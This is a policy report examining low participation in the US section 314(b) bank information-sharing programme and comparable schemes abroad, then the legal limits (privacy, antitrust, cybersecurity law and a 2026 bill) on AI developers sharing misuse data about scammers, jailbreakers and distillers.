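The lowest estimate of participation is under 2%, from Berkovic's *FinCEN 314(b) Information Sharing* on the website of Sphinx, which sells AI tools for compliance work. Berkovic compares roughly 6,100 registered institutions with more than 324,000 organisations that file reports under the Bank Secrecy Act. Both counts come from FinCEN (2025), the bureau's review of the year to September 2024.

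The numbers are right, but the comparison is misleading because the 324,000 are "registered financial institutions and other e-filers", and many of those other e-filers can't join the programme. For example, any business that receives more than $10,000 in cash from a customer must report it to FinCEN, but a furniture shop that files such a report can't use section 314(b) because it isn't a financial institution with an anti-money-laundering programme.

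A fairer comparison is with section 314(a), under which institutions must search their records when law enforcement asks through FinCEN. In the 2025 fiscal year FinCEN counted 13,887 institutions in that programme, and the number registered under section 314(b) was about 52% of that. This probably overstates the participation rate, because section 314(b) is also open to many small firms that FinCEN may not include in its 314(a) requests.

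BioCatch's *FinCEN’s new 314(b) guidance* estimates that 12.3% of eligible institutions take part, which implies that about 58,500 are eligible. BioCatch sells fraud-detection software, so it has an interest in describing a problem. Its breakdown by type of institution puts participation above 40% among banks, credit unions and securities brokers, and at about 2% among money services businesses, such as firms that transmit money or cash cheques. The overall rate is therefore low mostly because few money services businesses take part.

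Low registration among money services businesses is still a serious gap. They filed 1.26 million of the 4.8 million SARs in the 2025 fiscal year, about a quarter, but only about 380 had registered to share information. A bank that traces stolen money to a small money transmitter may be unable to safely ask the transmitter about the customer.

Counting institutions also gives a national bank the same weight as a village credit union. The ten institutions that filed the most SARs filed about 45% of the total in the 2024 fiscal year, down from 52% two years earlier (FinCEN, 2023). If those ten take part, the programme covers far more suspicious activity than the participation rate suggests. FinCEN doesn't report in its annual reviews whether they do, though it would be surprising if the largest banks had stayed out.

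### Registering, asking, answering and reporting

An institution can register and then never send or answer a request. FinCEN publishes how many institutions register and how many SARs mention section 314(b), but not how many requests institutions send or answer. It probably doesn't know those numbers, because institutions send requests directly to each other.

The table draws on the annual reviews and two editions of an infographic, including FinCEN's *Information Sharing Insights* for 2020. The first three rows cover calendar years, and the others cover fiscal years, which end in September.

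| Period | Registered institutions | Institutions citing 314(b) in a SAR | SARs citing 314(b) | Share of all SARs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Not given | 1,033 | 14,997 | Not given |
| 2019 | Over 7,000 | 1,236 | 15,861 | Not given |
| 2020 | Over 7,000 | 1,523 | 17,384 | Not given |
| Fiscal 2023 | 7,790 | About 1,300 | Over 26,400 | 0.6% |
| Fiscal 2024 | Over 6,100 | 1,693 | 48,223 | 1.0% |
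| Fiscal 2025 | Over 7,200 | Over 1,690 | Over 65,480 | 1.4% |

In the latest year, fewer than one in four registered institutions cited the programme in a SAR. The institutions that cited it did so in an average of 39 SARs each, so a minority seems to account for most of the use.

However, SARs are an imperfect measure of sharing. They leave out exchanges that cleared the customer, since the bank may then have had nothing to report, and exchanges that the bank didn't mention in its report. But one exchange can also lead to several SARs if each bank files its own. A mention also doesn't prove that anyone received an answer. The previous year's edition of FinCEN's *Information Sharing Insights* says that some of the 2019 SARs came from institutions that had sent a request, got no reply and filed a report based on their own assessment.

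Even the low share of SARs isn't clear evidence of underuse, because many suspicions involve only one bank. A teller who sees a customer pass a forged cheque, for example, may not need to ask another bank about it. To say how far 1.4% falls short, we'd need to know how many SARs would have benefited from an exchange, and nobody has published an estimate.

Despite the programme's origins, only about 80 of the 65,480 SARs in the latest year concerned terrorism.

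### Doubts about the law

The best official evidence about why institutions stay out is fairly old. The Treasury's Inspector General audited the programme, mostly in 2013, and published the results four years later as Treasury OIG's *FinCEN’s 314 Information Sharing Programs Are Useful But Need FinCEN’s Attention* (2017). The auditors interviewed officials from four federal bank regulators, and two of the officials suggested these reasons:

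- institutions worried about meeting the precise conditions of the safe harbor
- they worried about breaking financial privacy laws
- some small banks wrongly believed that participants always had to share information when asked.

An official from one regulator added that institutions feared losing business, because a competitor that learned about a customer's finances could tailor its prices to attract that customer. The rule forbids this use of shared information, but a bank might have trouble proving that a competitor had broken the rule.

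These explanations are plausible but secondhand. The auditors heard them from regulators, not from the banks that had stayed out, and didn't report how many banks held each view. The auditors also noted that FinCEN asked law enforcement agencies whether section 314(a) was useful but didn't ask financial institutions the same about section 314(b). An annual survey of institutions, including some that hadn't registered, would have been an easy way to find out.

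Uncertainty about what banks may share seems to have lasted longer. ABA Banking Journal's *GAO Report Highlights Federal Response to Trafficking, Money Laundering* (2022) summarises GAO's *Trafficking and Money Laundering*, which drew on comments from the banking industry. According to the journal, the report describes how the programme could improve with clearer expectations about what institutions can share and how quickly they should respond. The report came out about a year after the December 2020 guidance that was supposed to settle some of these questions, though GAO may have done some of its interviews before the guidance.

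FinCEN's statistics offer some indirect evidence that doubts about whether the safe harbor covered fraud affected how banks used section 314(b). In 2020, 85% of the SARs that cited section 314(b) listed money laundering as a category of suspicion and 19% listed fraud (a SAR can list several categories). Among all SARs in the 2023 fiscal year, 35% listed money laundering and 38% listed fraud (FinCEN, 2024). The years differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that banks were using the programme much less for fraud than for laundering, as we would expect if they had such doubts. Another possibility is that banks investigating fraud also listed money laundering to show that their sharing fell within the statute.

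There is less evidence that banks stay out of 314(b) for fear of revealing a SAR, though the fear would be reasonable because unlawfully disclosing one can be a crime. The regulators didn't mention this fear to the Inspector General. Berkovic says institutions often overstate the restriction on disclosing SARs, which suggests that some have cited it, but he doesn't say how many.

The regulators did not mention reputation either, and it seems unlikely to be a major reason. A bank might worry about how customers would react if they learned that it discussed them with competitors, but customers rarely find out.

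### Slow requests and missing answers

A bank that has no legal doubts may still decide that sharing isn't worth the trouble. FinCEN provides no standard form for requests and doesn't deliver them, so analysts have to write and send each one themselves. Berkovic says most institutions do this by email, so they can share only as much as their analysts can handle. Sphinx sells software for this work, which gives him a commercial reason to say so, but his description fits the rest of the evidence. At the end of 2019 the programme had 8,400 users at more than 7,000 institutions, so most institutions must have had only one registered contact, and a request may have to wait if that person is on holiday.

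An institution that receives a request may also have its own rules about what staff can disclose. Datos Insights' *Breaking Down Barriers* says these policies vary greatly and make collaboration inconsistent. An analyst may get a full answer from one bank and a refusal from another to the same question.

Unanswered requests are probably the programme's most damaging practical problem. FinCEN acknowledges that they happen, and Berkovic argues that institutions stop asking as a result. The problem could spread, because an institution that no longer expects useful answers has less reason to answer others. Nobody has published a response rate, so we don't know whether unanswered requests are rare or common.

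Under section 314(a), by contrast, institutions must search their records within two weeks of receiving a request from law enforcement and report any matches. The 1,065 requests in the 2025 fiscal year produced 64,259 positive responses. Law enforcement officials told the Inspector General that institutions almost always answered on time, so banks can evidently search their records quickly when they have to. But these requests are also easier to answer than those under section 314(b), because institutions mostly have to say whether a named person has an account or has made a transaction, not whether the person's behaviour looks suspicious.

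Free-riding could be one reason some registered institutions rarely answer requests. Answering takes staff time, and most of the benefit goes to the bank that asked. An institution has to register before other banks can safely send it warnings, but it can then benefit from their answers while rarely giving any itself. The published figures don't show whether an institution that rarely answers is free-riding or receives few requests.

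### Staying out has no penalty

The simplest explanation is that participation is voluntary and small institutions are busy with mandatory work. They must file SARs and reports on large cash transactions, check customers' identities and answer section 314(a) requests. A credit union with two compliance officers may reasonably put these duties first, especially if it sees only a few suspicious cases a year. Datos Insights suggests that some institutions may also have taken the programme's voluntary status as a sign that it isn't a priority.

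Joining may even create a risk. Berkovic argues that bank examiners have been reluctant to criticise an institution for staying out of a voluntary programme, but can criticise a participant for any mistake it makes in taking part. If so, a cautious compliance officer has a reason not to register. Berkovic cites no examination reports, so it isn't clear how often this happens.

Participation in section 314(b) has grown, but by less than a comparison with the mandatory programme, section 314(a), suggests. In December 2012, section 314(b) had 18% as many participating institutions as section 314(a). By the 2025 fiscal year it had 52% as many, partly because the number in section 314(a) had fallen from more than 22,000 to 13,887. If that number had stayed at 22,000, the figure would be about 33%.

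In July 2026 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many smaller banks, encouraged institutions to take part in section 314(b) sharing. Its notice, FDIC (2026), describes the programme as a way to share information, limit losses and detect more suspicious activity. Berkovic thinks the notice could change how examiners view banks that stay out. But participation is still voluntary, and the FDIC doesn't supervise money services businesses, where participation is lowest.

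The legal doubts, the workload and the lack of any obligation probably reinforce one another. A large bank can pay lawyers to resolve doubts about the safe harbor and employ a team to handle requests, while a small one can avoid both costs by not registering. Legal clarity alone would therefore probably do more for institutions that already want to share than for those with no strong reason to join.

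### Did clearer guidance help?

FinCEN has repeatedly tried to increase participation by explaining the law better. It issued guidance in 2009, but the regulators told the Inspector General's auditors that institutions still had concerns. In October 2013 it published a fact sheet on the programme's benefits and procedures. Participation rose from about 4,000 institutions in December 2012 to almost 5,500 three years later. FinCEN attributed the increase to the fact sheet and to its director's speeches to the industry. Both may well have helped, but the auditors reported no comparison that could rule out other causes.

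Registration continued to grow after that. FinCEN reported dramatic increases among casinos and insurance companies in 2016, and the total had passed 7,000 by the end of 2019. This growth came before FinCEN relaxed its guidance in December 2020.

The 2020 guidance doesn't seem to have brought in many new institutions. The categories in FinCEN's breakdown add up to 7,123 participants at the end of 2020 and about 7,245 in the 2025 fiscal year, an increase of less than 2%. The number of participating banks and credit unions rose from 4,279 to 4,458 by the 2023 fiscal year, as Money Laundering Watch's *FinCEN Releases Year in Review for FY 2023* (2024) reports, and then to about 4,500. The number of money services businesses fell from 486 to about 380.

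In between, the total rose to 7,790, fell to about 6,100 and recovered. Berkovic suggests that a change of online portal and institutions forgetting to renew may partly explain the fall. The quick recovery fits this explanation, but FinCEN hasn't confirmed it. During the same year, the number of SARs citing the programme rose by 83%, so the institutions that left can't have been important users. The number of registrations is a poor measure of how much sharing takes place.

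Use of section 314(b) has grown far more than registration. SARs citing it increased by only 16% between 2018 and 2020, but they had almost quadrupled by the 2025 fiscal year, while the number of institutions citing it rose by about 11%. Most of the growth therefore came from heavier use rather than new users. More reporting in general can't fully explain the growth, because total SARs grew by only about 4% between the 2023 and 2025 fiscal years, while those citing the programme more than doubled.

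It is harder to say how much of this is due to the guidance. The sharpest rise came in the 2024 fiscal year, about three years after FinCEN issued it. Banks may have needed time to change their procedures, but they may also have bought better software, faced more fraud or become more careful to mention the programme in SARs.

The clearest sign that the guidance made a difference is the growth in registered associations of institutions, from 6 to about 15, after FinCEN confirmed in December 2020 that outside companies could run them. The increase is small, but one association can give many members a shared system for sending and answering requests, and so could account for a lot of use.

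It is too early to judge the effect of the June 2026 fact sheet. Morrison Foerster says the fact sheet removed ambiguities that may have discouraged participation, particularly about fraud and real-time sharing. The figures for fiscal year 2026 will include less than four months after its publication, so the first full year of data will end in September 2027. If legal doubt about fraud was a major obstacle, the share of 314(b) SARs that list fraud should rise. If it matters more that sharing is voluntary and adds work, existing users may share more while the number of participants stays about the same, as happened after 2020.

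### Other designs in Singapore, Britain and the Netherlands

Other countries have tried to solve some of these problems by changing the design of the exchange.

Singapore's financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), launched a platform called COSMIC in April 2024 with six large banks. MAS owns and runs it, so the banks don't have to find one another's contacts or invent their own procedures. They can use it to request or provide information about a customer, or to warn the others. COSMIC initially covered the misuse of companies, the misuse of trade finance, and the financing of weapons proliferation. A bank may share information only when a customer's behaviour shows enough warning signs to pass a set threshold, which is higher for placing the customer on the shared watchlist than for requesting information.

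Sharing on COSMIC was voluntary at launch, but MAS said it planned to make some of it mandatory later. Mandatory sharing would address unanswered requests more directly than another fact sheet. Starting with six banks made the platform easier to manage, though a launderer could avoid it by using a smaller bank.

The United Kingdom changed the law without building a central platform. Since January 2024, the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 has protected banks and certain other firms from some civil claims, including claims for breach of confidence, when they share customer information to prevent or detect economic crime. A firm can share information when another firm asks, or send a warning after deciding to act against a customer, for example by closing the account. It can share directly or, in some sectors, through an intermediary that runs a database.

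The British protection is narrower than the American one because it doesn't override data protection law, so a firm still has to justify each disclosure under that law. The condition for warnings also prevents a firm from sending one about a customer who seems only slightly suspicious, although it can answer a question about that customer. Sharing is voluntary, as it is under section 314(b), so the British approach does little about institutions that don't want to take part.

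Five Dutch banks, including ING, Rabobank and ABN AMRO, went much further in 2020 when they founded Transactie Monitoring Nederland (TMNL) to search their business customers' payments together. The banks replaced identifying details with codes before combining the data. TMNL could then look for patterns across banks, such as money that passed through several and returned to its source. No bank had to become suspicious first, so such joint monitoring could in principle have connected Ellis's three deposits even if he had never asked the clerk about reporting.

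This design also raised the strongest privacy objections, because almost all the payments it examined were innocent. The Dutch data protection authority strongly criticised a government bill that would have let banks jointly monitor transactions on a larger scale. In 2024 the EU adopted anti-money-laundering rules that limit when institutions can share such data, and the banks decided to wind down TMNL's joint monitoring in its existing form.

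None of these schemes is a fair test of whether its design works better than section 314(b). COSMIC and the British provisions have operated for less than three years, and they involve different institutions and crimes. TMNL showed that competing banks were willing to build a joint monitoring system, but its legal basis did not last.

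## What legal protection do AI developers have when they share?

Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act can protect a US bank from lawsuits when it warns another about a customer. AI developers have no general protection of this kind. OpenAI may still be able to warn Anthropic legally about a romance scammer, but its lawyers would have to check the warning against antitrust law, privacy law and the company's promises to its customers. Their answer would depend largely on what the warning contained.

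Suppose OpenAI catches a scammer who poses as a widowed surgeon. It could describe the method to other companies, telling them that scammers are requesting portraits of surgeons and then love letters. It could share an indicator, such as the scammer's email address. Or it could share the scammer's prompts, which might include victims' messages that the scammer had pasted in for translation.

| Source of legal risk | Description of a method | Indicator, such as an email address | A user's prompts |
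|---|---|---|---|
| Antitrust law | Low risk | Low risk if each company decides for itself what to do | Low risk for a scammer's prompts, higher if they reveal a business's plans |
| Stored Communications Act (US) | Little risk if it reveals no user's messages | Generally allows disclosure to another company | May forbid disclosure unless an exception applies |
| EU data-protection law | Doesn't apply if nobody can be identified | Requires a legal basis | Requires a legal basis, with stricter rules for sensitive details |
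| Customer contracts | Rarely an obstacle | Depends on the privacy terms | Often confidential, especially for business customers |

### Privacy law and customer contracts

In the United States, the main obstacle to sharing prompts is the Stored Communications Act of 1986. It covers companies that carry, store or process communications for the public, and it protects the contents of a communication much more strictly than other records about the customer. A company covered by the Act may generally give another company a customer's name, email address or payment details, but it needs an exception to reveal the contents. (The rules on records are stricter when the recipient is the government, so a provider may be freer to give a scammer's email address to a competitor than to the police.)

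"Contents" includes any information about the substance or meaning of a communication. OpenAI might therefore be allowed to tell Anthropic that an email address belonged to a banned user, but not that the user had asked for love letters signed by a surgeon. This is a serious limitation because much of the evidence against a scammer is what they asked for. In the earlier example of five weak signals, a provider that noticed a batch of near-identical messages to strangers might be unable to tell the others.

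A provider can reveal contents with the user's consent. It might get this through its terms of service, though a court might not accept a vague clause as consent. It can also reveal contents when necessary to protect its own rights or property. That exception fits a stolen key or a distillation campaign better than a romance scam, because the provider is the victim in the first two.

Congress wrote the Act with email and rented computer storage in mind, so how it applies to chatbots is unclear. OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT users are writing to OpenAI, which as the recipient can agree to the disclosure. A customer could reply that OpenAI is only processing text on the customer's behalf. Since customers can sue over unlawful disclosures, a cautious lawyer would probably let investigators share the scammer's email address but not the letters.

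In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts sharing indicators as well as prompts, because an email address is usually personal data and a network address often is too. A company needs a legal basis for each disclosure. The most likely one is "legitimate interests", which requires the company to weigh its reasons for sharing against the person's rights. The GDPR's preamble describes fraud prevention as a legitimate interest, so a warning about a scammer has a reasonable chance of passing that test. However, the GDPR sets tighter limits on data about criminal offences, which a list of suspected fraudsters may contain, and on details such as health and political opinions, which people often mention to chatbots. For the most serious breaches, regulators can fine a large company up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover.

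Providers also make contractual promises about data, which vary by customer. Consumer privacy policies commonly let a provider disclose data to prevent fraud or abuse. Business customers often negotiate stricter terms that require the provider to keep their data confidential and use it only on their instructions. A scammer is unlikely to sue over a broken promise, but an innocent company might well sue if its trade secrets reached a competitor. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can also take action against companies that break their privacy promises, on the grounds that they deceived consumers.

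### Antitrust law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, explains that courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as fixing prices or dividing up a market, as illegal regardless of their effects. Courts judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harms. Exchanges of security data usually fall under the rule of reason because they don't by themselves set prices or limit what anyone sells. For example, if OpenAI and Anthropic exchanged scammers' email addresses, honest customers probably wouldn't pay more as a result.

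The risk is greater if companies agree on what to do with the information. If several developers jointly decided to ban a reseller, for example, the reseller could accuse them of a boycott. Each company can reduce this risk by investigating and deciding for itself. Companies also have to be careful about sharing details of large customers, costs or unreleased models, which competitors could use to coordinate prices or product launches.

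In April 2014 the two federal antitrust agencies, the Department of Justice and the FTC, said in a joint statement that antitrust law was not, and should not be, "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, the statement concerned technical information such as indicators and defensive measures, not prices, output, customers or strategic plans. A network address used for hacking fits this description well, but a company that shared one used by a romance scammer could only argue that the same reasoning should apply.

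The agencies also had general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which they issued in 2000 and withdrew in December 2024. With the withdrawal, lawyers lost a framework for predicting how the agencies would view a collaboration. The guidelines included "safety zones" for collaborations that the agencies would normally leave alone, but the leading AI developers would probably have been too big for the main one, which covered companies with a combined market share of up to 20%. The withdrawal didn't change the Sherman Act or the court decisions that interpret it, and the 2014 statement was a separate document.

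Felstead reports that the agencies considered the guidelines outdated. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, voted against withdrawing them. aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel* quotes him as saying the decision "left millions of businesses in the dark". The agencies asked for comments on a replacement in early 2026 but had not published one by July. By October the Department of Justice was reportedly considering updated guidance.

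### What the Frontier Model Forum's director told Congress

The best-known evidence that antitrust law discourages AI developers from sharing information is testimony by Chris Meserole, executive director of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF). He told a House subcommittee on 4 June 2026 that antitrust law had led the FMF to take "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how members could identify distillation, and that members had not discussed how to counter it.

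Meserole made the remark when answering a question from Representative Vince Fong. In his written testimony, he asks more mildly for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export-control law. The House Committee on Homeland Security's official hearing page, *The AI Security Landscape*, confirms the date and the witnesses. Its summary of the hearing, *AI, Cybersecurity Leaders Stress the Need for US Leadership* (2026), quotes him on distillation but not on antitrust. The wording here comes from Hendrix's unofficial transcript, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (2026), which carries a warning about possible small errors.

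The remark is evidence of caution, but it doesn't show that antitrust law has stopped AI developers from sharing. The FMF already had its agreement on threat information, and OpenAI tipped off Anthropic about the operation in Kenya. Distillation is also unusually sensitive for competitors to discuss, because the companies' profits are at stake and a joint response might involve limiting who can buy access. Still, if members were cautious even about discussing how to recognise distillation, they may be slow to share other warnings.

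### The 2015 law on cyber threats

Companies that share data about hacking have much better protection. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets them give a "cyber threat indicator" to one another or to the federal government for a cybersecurity purpose. This permission applies "notwithstanding any other provision of law", so it overrides the Stored Communications Act. The Act also lifts antitrust liability and bars lawsuits over sharing that follows its rules. Before sharing, a company must remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat. The Act is the closest thing AI developers have to section 314(b).

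The protection covers only cybersecurity threats, which the Act defines as actions that may result in an unauthorized effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a computer system or the information on it. The definition excludes actions that "solely" violate consumer terms of service. An indicator is information needed to describe or identify a threat, for example a way of defeating a security control or of tricking a legitimate user into helping to defeat one.

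If a hacker asked ChatGPT to improve some malware, OpenAI could use the Act to share the address of the server that controls the malware, and probably the relevant parts of the code. It could also share a phishing email designed to steal passwords. A romance scammer's email address would not normally qualify, because the victim sends the money willingly, nobody breaks into a computer, and the scammer may have done nothing to OpenAI except break its terms of service.

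Jailbreaks and distillation are harder to classify. A jailbreak defeats a model's safeguards, but these mostly limit what the model will write rather than protect data on the provider's computers. Someone who distils a model with stolen keys is more likely to count as a threat than someone who pays for an account and breaks the terms of service. Felstead sees "some merit" in the argument that the Act covers some research shared between AI developers, but recommends a clearer law.

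The Act was still in force at the start of December 2026, and MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the latest extension runs through 11 December. The Act was originally due to expire in September 2025 and lapsed for about six weeks that autumn before Congress revived it. The House has passed a version of the annual defence bill that would extend the Act through 2035, but the Senate had not begun debating its own defence bill by early November. A longer extension has had support from both parties, and The Record's *With less than a month to go, House panel votes* (2025) reports that a House committee approved one by 25 votes to 0. If the Act expires, its protection will continue only for earlier exchanges.

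### The 2026 bill

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, want to give companies similar antitrust protection when they share information about AI security. On 23 July 2026 they introduced S. 5105, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, and a bipartisan group introduced the matching H.R. 9914 in the House. The text of U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* covers six risks, each of which is the potential for AI to:

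- be stolen, distilled, weaponised, trained, developed or deployed by a "covered nation" (China, Russia, Iran or North Korea), or by an entity that such a nation owns, controls or directs, in a way that significantly threatens national security
- substantially help someone to develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon
- disrupt critical infrastructure, or cause a loss of control over it, with a significant impact on security or public health and safety
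- substantially reduce people's ability to oversee, restrict or shut down the AI
- improve AI autonomously in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the dangers above
- be vulnerable to unauthorized access that creates a substantial risk of any of those dangers, or that benefits a covered nation or is under its control.

Companies could share information about these risks, or help one another address them, without breaking antitrust law. They would have to act in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of security, meaning at most an insubstantial part of what they did could serve another purpose. A company that received information would also need reasonable internal controls to limit other uses. For example, it might stop its sales staff from seeing a competitor's list of suspicious customers.

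If sued, the companies would have to prove that they had more likely than not acted in good faith and exclusively for this purpose. This could be difficult with distillation. Because distillation costs the companies money, a plaintiff could argue that protecting profits was a substantial part of their purpose. Even if the companies won this argument, they could still face an injunction, a court order to stop, if the Attorney General showed that their actions were reasonably likely to increase the risks overall.

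The bill's exemption covers only antitrust law, whereas section 314(b) also protects banks from claims under privacy laws and contracts. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* cites a think tank's list of information that could help companies fight distillation: account indicators, network origins, patterns of behaviour and hashed (scrambled) prompts. Even if the bill passed, companies would have to check whether sharing behaviour patterns or hashed prompts revealed the contents of users' messages. The bill wouldn't protect them if it did, though they might be able to rely on the exception for protecting their own property.

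### Which kinds of misuse would qualify?

The bill doesn't cover ordinary scams because none of its six risks includes fraud. A scam run from China, like the fake-dating studio's, is covered only if the Chinese state owns, controls or directs the scammers, or if their scheme creates one of the six risks.

An influence operation would qualify under the first risk if a covered nation, or an entity it controlled, used AI in a way that significantly threatened national security. A campaign as unsuccessful as the one against Japan's prime minister might fail that test. It may be easier to qualify under the last risk, which covers unauthorized "access or use" for the benefit of a covered nation and doesn't repeat the national-security test. An official who used ChatGPT from China, where OpenAI doesn't allow access, could therefore qualify. A marketing company working for a private client would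 not, and the operation in Kenya would qualify only if a covered nation was behind it or it created another of the listed risks.

The bill may not cover every distillation campaign, although distillation is its sponsors' main example. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax are commercial companies, so to rely on the exemption in their cases, American developers might have to show that the Chinese state directed the copying, or that the copying created a substantial risk of another listed danger, such as a model that helps people build cyber weapons.

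The table compares the two laws as applied to some typical pieces of information. No court has decided these questions for AI misuse.

| Information | Would the 2015 Act cover it? | Would the 2026 bill cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Address of a server that controls malware | Yes | If AI helped to build an offensive cyber weapon or the malware threatens critical infrastructure |
| Phishing email designed to steal passwords | Yes | Perhaps, under the same conditions |
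| Jailbreak for getting advice on biological weapons | Arguable | Yes |
| Accounts that a Chinese company uses for distillation | Arguable | Probably, though the developers may have to prove state control or another danger |
| Account of a Chinese official who runs an influence operation | No | Probably |
| Account of a marketing company that runs one for a private client | No | No |
| Romance scammer's email address | No | No |

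### The bill's progress

Neither version appears to have become law by the start of December 2026. The House sent its version to the Judiciary Committee (U.S. House of Representatives, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, 2026). The sponsors' best chance is probably the annual defence bill, which often includes other measures. In June, Representative Bob Latta proposed adding a similar exemption to that bill (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*).

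Reports from September differ on whether the exemption was added to the defence bill. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, describes an attempt to add it. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, citing a Bloomberg story with an unnamed source, says that the legislation had been "folded into" the bill. Even if the second account is right, the two chambers could still drop the exemption in negotiations. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that lawmakers were still arguing over the bill's contents in November.

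If the exemption bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, but the bill has sponsors from both parties, so it could still pass.

### Do AI developers need an exemption?

Supporters of the bill argue that legal uncertainty discourages sharing even where the law would probably allow it. According to the Just Security article, whose authors helped develop the proposal, a researcher who discovers a threat may want to call a counterpart at another company immediately, but in-house lawyers can't easily approve such calls in advance because antitrust questions depend so much on the facts. Asking the Department of Justice for its view can take months, and small companies can afford less legal advice.

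Agency guidance would be quicker than a law, but it wouldn't protect companies from private lawsuits or state-law claims. Just Security points out that the 2014 statement on cybersecurity left enough doubt that Congress passed the 2015 Act only 20 months later. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) lists Google and Health-ISAC, through which health organisations exchange security warnings, among the bill's supporters.

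Antitrust officials from both parties doubt that companies need an exemption. Mondaq quotes Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, as saying that antitrust laws "don't prohibit that kind of work". Stanley Woodward, who now runs the division, also suggested that existing law was sufficient, and offered to meet any leading AI developer with a concern. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety* reports that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to coordinate on safety.

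These statements should reassure companies that want to exchange technical data about threats. But a private plaintiff can still sue, regardless of the Department of Justice's position, and may claim three times its losses.

If the officials are right, companies may be using antitrust law partly as an excuse. A company might not want to help a competitor, reveal its own weaknesses or spend staff time on somebody else's problem. Just Security acknowledges that competitive pressure and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group, supports the bill partly because companies would "lose the excuse for staying silent". Outsiders can't easily tell how much of the reluctance is legal, since a company with commercial reasons to keep quiet can also cite legal concerns. An exemption for sharing would be one way to find out, because it would show whether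 companies share more once the legal risk is removed.

The bill's most controversial clause would let companies agree to delay or limit the development or release of AI to reduce one of the six risks, provided they first notified the Department of Justice in writing. Felstead sees value in such pauses but warns that a court could readily treat one as a restriction on output, which is a classic antitrust violation. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* adds that existing laws offer only partial protection. For example, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act helps companies that do joint research, but excludes agreements to restrict output.

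Critics worry that companies would use this clause to avoid competing. A developer that had fallen behind might welcome a joint delay that kept a competitor's better model off the market. The bill's safeguards have gaps. Companies would have to notify the Department of Justice but not wait for its approval, the public would have no right to see the notice, and the delay could last indefinitely. The bill says the exemption doesn't permit price-fixing or boycotts, but that provision applies only to the clause on sharing. If someone sued, companies would still have to prove that security was their exclusive purpose, so a disguised cartel would be risky. But customers and smaller competitors might not know there was an agreement to challenge.

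Ferguson said in September that he would be "deeply suspicious" of requests for an antitrust exemption, and compared them to "moat digging", an attempt to keep out new competitors. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports similar concerns among lawmakers and some smaller companies. They were reacting to proposals for the largest developers to coordinate on safety. Those proposals became prominent after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development. The objections are much less persuasive against sharing hackers' network addresses.

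The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* suggests a compromise that would require companies using the exemption to release capable open-weight models on a regular schedule. This would give smaller firms more to compete with, but also give scammers and hackers more models to run without any provider monitoring their use. A simpler compromise would be to pass the clause on sharing without the one on delays, because exchanging threat data rarely reduces competition, whereas a joint delay almost inherently does.

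## What could providers exchange without exposing or wrongly banning innocent users?

A safe harbor from lawsuits wouldn't stop AI developers from harming customers by mistake. If OpenAI shares a user's details with Anthropic, it may expose someone who did nothing wrong. If Anthropic then trusts OpenAI's judgement without checking it, that person may lose accounts at both companies. These risks depend on what the companies share and what they do with it. Describing a scammer's methods endangers almost nobody. Sharing account details is riskier, though cryptography can hide most of them from the other company. Requiring every company to investigate for itself can also stop some mistakes from spreading.

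### From methods to prompts

The table ranks five kinds of information from least to most revealing. The lifetimes are rough estimates.

| Information | Usefulness to another provider | How soon it goes stale | Whom it may expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of a method | Helps to recognise similar requests, but not to find the actor | Months, until actors change their approach | Almost nobody |
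| Infrastructure indicator, such as a web domain or network address | Can link accounts if few honest people use the same domain or address | Hours or days for many network addresses, months for some domains | Other people on the same network or server |
| Account identifier, such as an email address, phone number or payment card | The most direct way to find the same person's other accounts | Almost at once for a throwaway email address, years for some phone numbers | The account's owner, or a victim of identity theft |
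| Behavioural pattern, such as working hours and the order of requests | Can link an actor who changes every other detail, but with less certainty | Months or longer, because habits are hard to change | The user, and honest people with similar habits |
| Prompts | The best evidence of what the actor wants | Exact wording changes quickly, but the evidence of purpose lasts | The user, and anyone whose messages or data the prompts contain |

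Even a description of a method can cause mistakes if a provider applies it crudely. If OpenAI warned that scammers were requesting portraits of surgeons, another company might start flagging real surgeons who wanted a picture for their clinic's website. But the warning wouldn't name anyone, and the second company could test a new filter on its own records before using it.

An infrastructure indicator, such as a domain or network address, is more useful when fewer people use it. Hardly anyone outside an influence operation will ask a model to write articles for one of the operation's fake news sites, so a request that mentions the site's domain is strong evidence that the user is involved. But a VPN's network address may serve thousands of people in a day, most of them honest, so a company that shares one should include when the actor used it.

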